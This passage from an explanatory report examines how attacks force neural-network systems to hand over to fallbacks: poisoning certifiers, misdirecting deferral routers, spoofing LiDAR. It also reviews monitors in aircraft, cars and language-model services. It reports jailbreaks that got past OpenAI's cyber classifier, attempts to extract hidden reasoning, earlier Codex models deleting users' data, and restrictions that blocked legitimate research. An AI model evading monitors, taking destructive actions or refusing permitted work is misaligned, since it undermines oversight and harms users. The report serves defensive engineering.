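| Fallback | Its utility | Total at a = 5% | Total at a = 80% |
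|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits for a tow | 40% | 92.25% | 51% |
| Continues slowly | 85% | 94.5% | 87% |

The loss is the increase in *a* times the difference between the two utilities. The same attack therefore causes a loss of about 41 percentage points with the first fallback and 7.5 with the second.

A fallback can also be as good as the network but slower. The average time per input is then the network's time plus a times the fallback's time, because the network always runs first. If the network takes 5 milliseconds and a human reviewer takes 5 seconds, the average rises from 0.255 seconds at a = 5% to about 4 seconds at a = 80%. A team of reviewers sized for a = 5% would soon have a growing queue.

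Lorenz and colleagues tested the attacks on German traffic signs and handwritten digits, with a small white square as the trigger. They report the share of answers the certifier could prove stable, and the abstention rates below are 100% minus that share. For the traffic signs, the attacker added training images equal to 1% of the data, and the required radius was just over one brightness step. For the digits, the attacker controlled the training, and the radius was about 13 steps.

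| Images and training method | Trigger, untouched network | Trigger, attacked network | Ordinary images, attacked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 52.7% | 86.9% | 61.6% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | 36.9% | 82.5% | 43.6% |
| Traffic signs, training for certification | 17.0% | 59.2% | 17.8% |
| Digits, training for certification | 5.2% | 100% | 5.9% |

On ordinary images, the attacks raised abstention by 1 to 8 points and hardly changed accuracy. Engineers without an untouched network to compare against could easily miss these changes. A test on ordinary images would also greatly underestimate how often the fallback might have to act.

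According to the paper's summary, poisoning 1% of the data reduces certified answers by up to 95 points, but that drop comes from the digit experiment in which the attacker controlled the training. According to the summary of the published version, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2023), *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, poisoning 1% can make the network unavailable for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. The earlier version does contain four such cases, but in those cases the unpoisoned networks already abstained on between 66% and 96% of the same images.

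Certification also scales badly. With a larger traffic sign network, the certifier abstained on 80% of ordinary images and 90% of images with the trigger. A monitor that abstained this often would be of little use even without an attack.

In one setting, an attempt to force handovers would probably have led to evasion instead. For digit networks trained for certification at the largest radius, the certifier abstained on only 6.4% of images with the trigger after data poisoning. Networks trained this way averaged 8.8% accuracy on such images, so most of the certified answers were probably wrong, even though each had a proof of stability.

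Existing defences against hidden triggers did not stop the attack. Removing inactive parts of one digit-recognition network lowered its abstention rate on images with the trigger from 84.4% to 62.0%, compared with 9.2% on ordinary images. Two tools for finding such triggers detected nothing, probably because they look for triggers that push inputs towards one particular label, which this attack does not do.

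Poisoned data is a particular concern for systems that retrain on their own handovers, because an attacker who can cause handovers also influences the next training set. For example, 1,000 images from such handovers would make up 1% of a 100,000-image training set. Engineers should therefore check where a handover came from before they train on it.

### Sending the decision to the wrong expert

Some systems have several fallbacks and learn which one to use, which researchers call learning to defer. A separate network, here called the router, scores the main model and each fallback, then gives the input to the one with the highest score. On a taxiing aircraft, the router could choose between the camera network, a controller that uses position data, and a remote pilot.

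*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack on the router, both using small changes to the input. An untargeted attack moves the decision away from the best choice, and a targeted attack sends the case to an expert the attacker chooses, perhaps the weakest one or one that earns a fee for each case.

Their defence, SARD, penalises the router during training for the largest change in its scores that a small change to the input can cause. They compared it with an earlier method on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, using simulated experts who were usually right only in certain categories.

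| Input | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Attack towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Attack towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD lost 5.8 points on unaltered images and gained 32.6 under the untargeted attack. If every error is equally bad, it is the better choice once about 15% of inputs are under attack. In an object detection test, it lost only 0.5 points on unaltered images and gained 29.3 under attack, so the share needed was below 2%. In predicting house prices, SARD and the earlier method had the same error on unaltered data. Under attack, SARD's error stayed almost the same, while the earlier method's more than doubled in the worst case.

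Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training that brings a suitable loss close to its minimum also brings the router's worst-case loss close to the best achievable, apart from any shortcomings of the main model. This guarantee doesn't certify any individual decision, and the best achievable router could still make many mistakes. The bound for the loss that SARD uses is weaker because it compares that loss with the minimum of a different, smaller one, so even perfect training may leave a gap.

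The analysis also assumes that the attack affects only the router, while the main model and the experts answer as if the input were unaltered. That is plausible for a doctor who examines the patient in person. In a vehicle, the altered image would reach both the router and the steering network, and a remote pilot might see it too.

### Misleading the safety controller

The attacks described so far act on the network, its monitor or the router. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) examines what happens when false sensor data reaches the safety controller. The study simulated a car with two simple, rule-based controllers. Automatic emergency braking acts when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead.

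An attacker can place objects near the road that make a LiDAR system miss real obstacles or report false ones. Ganiuly and colleagues inserted these errors directly into the list of detected obstacles instead of simulating the objects, so their study measures the effects of the errors, not how easily an attacker could cause them.

Both kinds of attack worked in highway driving. When the car ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none under normal conditions. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. When a phantom obstacle appeared, the car braked hard in 41.8% of runs. It never hit anything as a result, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds, which makes a rear-end collision more likely. Flickering detections made the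 car brake and accelerate repeatedly in about half the runs.

In all these cases, the controllers followed their rules. Verifying a safety controller's logic therefore doesn't protect it if the proof assumes its sensor data is correct.

Three safeguards together cut collisions across all scenarios by 68.9% and false braking by 54.1%. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three frames in a row before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. Limiting the braking command's rate of change reduced jerky motion by 41.2%. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut highway collisions after a car vanished from detection from 27.3% to 9.4%, but made trips 6.8% longer.

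Like any rule that waits for repeated alarms, the three-frame rule also delays braking for real obstacles. It works mainly because most of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. An attacker who knew the rule would try to keep the phantom visible longer, and the study doesn't report a test against such an attacker.

The figures for the normal runs seem inconsistent, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. The time to collision reportedly never fell below 1.6 seconds in these runs, yet emergency braking, which has a limit of 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1% of them. The controller may have used different estimates, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

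### Which defences are worth having?

Independent sensors make an attack harder, but the benefit depends on how the system combines their readings. Suppose an attacker can make any one sensor report a false obstacle 10% of the time, or miss a real obstacle 10% of the time, and the sensors fail independently.

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears to | False obstacle causes braking | Car misses a real obstacle |
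|---|---|---|
| its only sensor | 10% | 10% |
| either of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| both of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| at least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, protecting against one threat increases exposure to the other, and reducing both requires a third sensor. The figures understate the risk if one object can mislead several sensors at once.

A robust router such as SARD helps when the choice of fallback has to depend on a camera image, but it often doesn't have to. If a rule selects the fallback from the vehicle's speed and its distance from the kerb, both measured without the camera, an altered image can't affect which fallback is chosen. The attacker may still be able to trigger the handover.

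Engineers may also want to limit repeated handovers. It is safer to limit how often the network may regain control than to ignore alarms after the first few. If later alarms were ignored, an attacker could trigger false ones until the limit is reached and then cause a real failure. After three handovers in ten minutes, for example, the fallback controller could keep control, drive the vehicle to a place where it can wait, and report the problem. This prevents both rapid switching and the false-alarm attack, but it lets an attacker take the vehicle out of service by triggering three alarms. If several vehicles hand over at the same spot, the operator can also send others around it while someone looks for the cause.

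A better fallback reduces the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. In the taxiing example, raising the fallback's utility from 40% to 85% cut the loss from 41 points to 7.5, although the attacker forced just as many handovers. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load, not only the occasional difficult case. They also suggest proving a limit on how often an attacker can make the system abstain, which engineers could use to plan the fallback's capacity.

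A fallback as good as the network would make forcing a handover pointless, but it would also remove most of the reason to use the network. A realistic aim is a fallback that does the task more slowly and stays out of the way of others. For example, an attacker gains much less from forcing a handover if the aircraft can still taxi slowly to its stand using position data than if it stops on the taxiway, provided the attacker can't also falsify that data.

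## Which deployed systems and rules use this arrangement?

Automatic handover is in everyday use, but systems that also retrain a network on the failures that triggered the handovers are hard to find outside research. The table compares one system from each of three fields.

| | F-16 ground collision avoidance | Connected Dependability Cage | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in service since 2014 | research car | public service since February 2026 |
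| Search for failures | flight tests | two staged scenes | 3,526 hours of attempts to get past the monitor |
| Retraining | none, because the controller is a pilot | on one recorded scene | on one known type of failure |
| Monitor | compares the predicted path with the terrain | compares perception models and looks for unfamiliar scenes | two classifiers in sequence |
| Threshold | the last moment at which pulling up still works | derived from a hazard analysis | at least 90% recall for the first classifier |
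| Fallback | automatic pull-up | emergency stop, with a second perception path planned | a less capable model |

### Taking over from a pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Defence Blog, the system acts without pilot input, but the pilot can override it.

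Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists two competing requirements. The system must prevent ground collisions, but it must activate only when necessary, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. The right height to activate therefore depends on how steep the dive is. Suppose an F-16 flies at 250 metres per second and its path curves upwards at 4 g. It loses about 213 metres while pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 796 metres while pulling out of a 60-degree dive, not counting the time it takes to roll upright. A system that always activated at 500 metres would act too early in the first case and too late in the second.

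The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One rescued pilot, a trainee, had lost consciousness under high g-forces, according to Edwards Air Force Base, so a warning would not have helped him. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes another case in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

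The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are correct, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. We can't confirm this from the number of rescues, which excludes the crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also excludes unnecessary pull-ups.

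Auto GCAS is good evidence that a late, automatic handover can save lives when engineers can calculate what the fallback needs. But it has no neural network to attack or retrain. It also relies on a terrain map, and no comparable map exists of the camera images that will cause errors in a network steering a taxiing aircraft.

ASTM F3269, a practice from the standards body ASTM International, describes a more general version for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way. It is essentially the Simplex architecture, with a recovery function as the fallback. The complex function could be a neural network, but the practice only covers limiting its behaviour during operation and doesn't address finding adversarial inputs or retraining on them.

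### A test car with two monitors

The *Connected Dependability Cage* comes closer to the full arrangement. Its first monitor compares the objects that different AI models detect in a zone around the car. This zone grows and shifts with the car's speed and steering. If one model disagrees with the majority, the system excludes that model. The second monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data, and is meant to switch the car to a perception path without AI. That path groups LiDAR points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording for later retraining.

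The researchers tested the monitors separately, using a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In the first test, they put a picture of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, the LiDAR model assigned it no vehicle class, and the Volkswagen made an emergency stop. Two models that disagree have no majority, so the test could not show whether the system can exclude a faulty model and keep driving.

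In the second test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person, the monitor raised no alarm and the car made no emergency stop. This shows that the recording can be used for retraining, but the missing alarm is an improvement only if the car now avoids the person without it. The paper doesn't report whether the car does, and it gives no results for other people, postures or places.

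The switch to the path without AI has not yet been validated. A person lying down may not fit the cylinder that represents a pedestrian, so this fallback could fail in the same scene that triggers it. Keeping only flagged scenes makes sense because the project's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, but a failure that neither monitor notices never reaches the training data this way.

Zheng and colleagues propose a fuller version of this arrangement, in which testing supplies both the known failure modes and the calibrated thresholds for a Simplex-style system, but their proposal is a research agenda rather than a working vehicle.

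### Language models that hand over to weaker models

Some developers of language models also use a monitor and a fallback. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a model that writes code and runs commands. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was capable of automating serious cyberattacks, so it added a two-stage monitor.

1. A fast classifier decides whether a request or response concerns cybersecurity.
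2. If it does, a slower model judges how dangerous the content is.
3. The system can then block the content, send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, or count the alarm against the user's account.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the less capable model. Users can check their request logs to see which model answered, and can regain access to the more capable one by verifying their identity.

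OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold so that it recognises at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second stage caught 77.8% of risky requests and 88.8% of risky responses, but only 37.1% of its alarms on requests and 24.1% on responses were correct. If both stages did this well in ordinary use, they would together catch about 80% of risky responses (0.9 × 0.888). The true figure may be higher, because ordinary cases are easier.

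OpenAI also funded a search for failures. Testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of searching. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past the monitor for each of six dangerous tasks. Another 2,151 hours of testing produced 132 confirmed cases that the monitor should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

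The system card states that OpenAI will patch these gaps and that the missed cases provide a test set for the monitor, but not that they became training data for GPT-5.3-Codex. The clearest example of retraining on a failure involves destructive actions, such as deleting data, which earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt when a user had edited the same files. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone.

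OpenAI changed which high-risk requests its two new models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well, according to passages from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Testing therefore led directly to a change in the models' behaviour, but the quoted passages don't show whether the successful attacks became training examples. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the stricter limits hinder some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

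OpenAI tested one set of updated safeguards with new attacks instead of replaying old ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which others could use to train a copy. The attempts succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the result doesn't separate the effects of training and the monitor.

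*Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also hands requests over to an older model, Opus 4.8, when classifiers detect certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests. That figure measures how often the fallback is used, not the classifiers' threshold or recall.

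A later version, Fable 5.2, still hands some cybersecurity requests over to Opus 4.8. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic observed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. This could mean that the monitor raises fewer false alarms, as the headline says, or that it misses more dangerous requests. In an independent evaluation, a request for a plan to make an application more secure triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, which suggests that false alarms remain.

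Anthropic first applied some of Fable 5's restrictions without telling users. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that these restrictions affected research on language models and that Anthropic replaced them on 10 June 2026 with blocks or rerouting that users are told about. Without a notice, users can't tell a handover from a bad answer, so they can't report false alarms.

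In another Anthropic monitor, Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding and flags possible harm for later investigation, but the monitor never hands over to a fallback. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that it finds 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between the two monitors, so they leave out any harm that both miss.

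### Why a weaker model can be the safer one

In a vehicle, a less capable fallback has to take over earlier because it can recover from fewer states. But a weaker language model can be a safer fallback because the danger is giving an attacker competent help, and the benefit depends on how much weaker the model is. In one test of exploiting known flaws in websites, GPT-5.2-Codex, a relative of the fallback model, succeeded in 87% of cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 90%. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below its High threshold for cybersecurity because its operations were not consistent enough.

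A text service can also hold back an answer while the monitor checks it, whereas an aircraft keeps moving during the check. This advantage is smaller when the model runs commands, because a handover can't restore files the model has already deleted.

Attackers of an online service can easily try hundreds of phrasings, which is one reason to track alarms across a whole account. Failures are also harder to label than in aircraft tests. A simulator can determine whether an aircraft left the runway, but whether a security question is dangerous depends on who is asking and on a policy that the developer can change. OpenAI has since updated the policy behind the testers' labels, so those labels follow an earlier version.

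### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but it doesn't generally require a fallback. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Adversarial training and a runtime monitor could both help, but the article doesn't prescribe either. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

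Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, people must be able to override the system's output, halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't set a response time, so a stop button could satisfy its wording even if a person would press it too late.

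An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, but the Act requires the EU to take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. Providers of the most capable general-purpose language models have separate duties, which include adversarial testing but not a fallback model.

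### Is there a required number?

None of these rules sets a numerical resilience threshold, such as a minimum adversarial distance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. The ten-second rule in UN Regulation No. 157 concerns the driver's response, not the network.

The technical standards also leave developers to choose the numerical limits. ASTM F3269 can't set one limit for every aircraft, because the right limit depends on what the recovery function can do. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, has developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those of the vehicle function. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them. It asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust in adverse conditions, but doesn't set a common pass mark.

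A universal threshold would make little sense, because the right one depends on the distance measure and on how much room the vehicle has left. A rule could still require developers to publish their threshold, its recall and false alarm rate, and the time the fallback needs. Regulators could then check whether the threshold suits the system.
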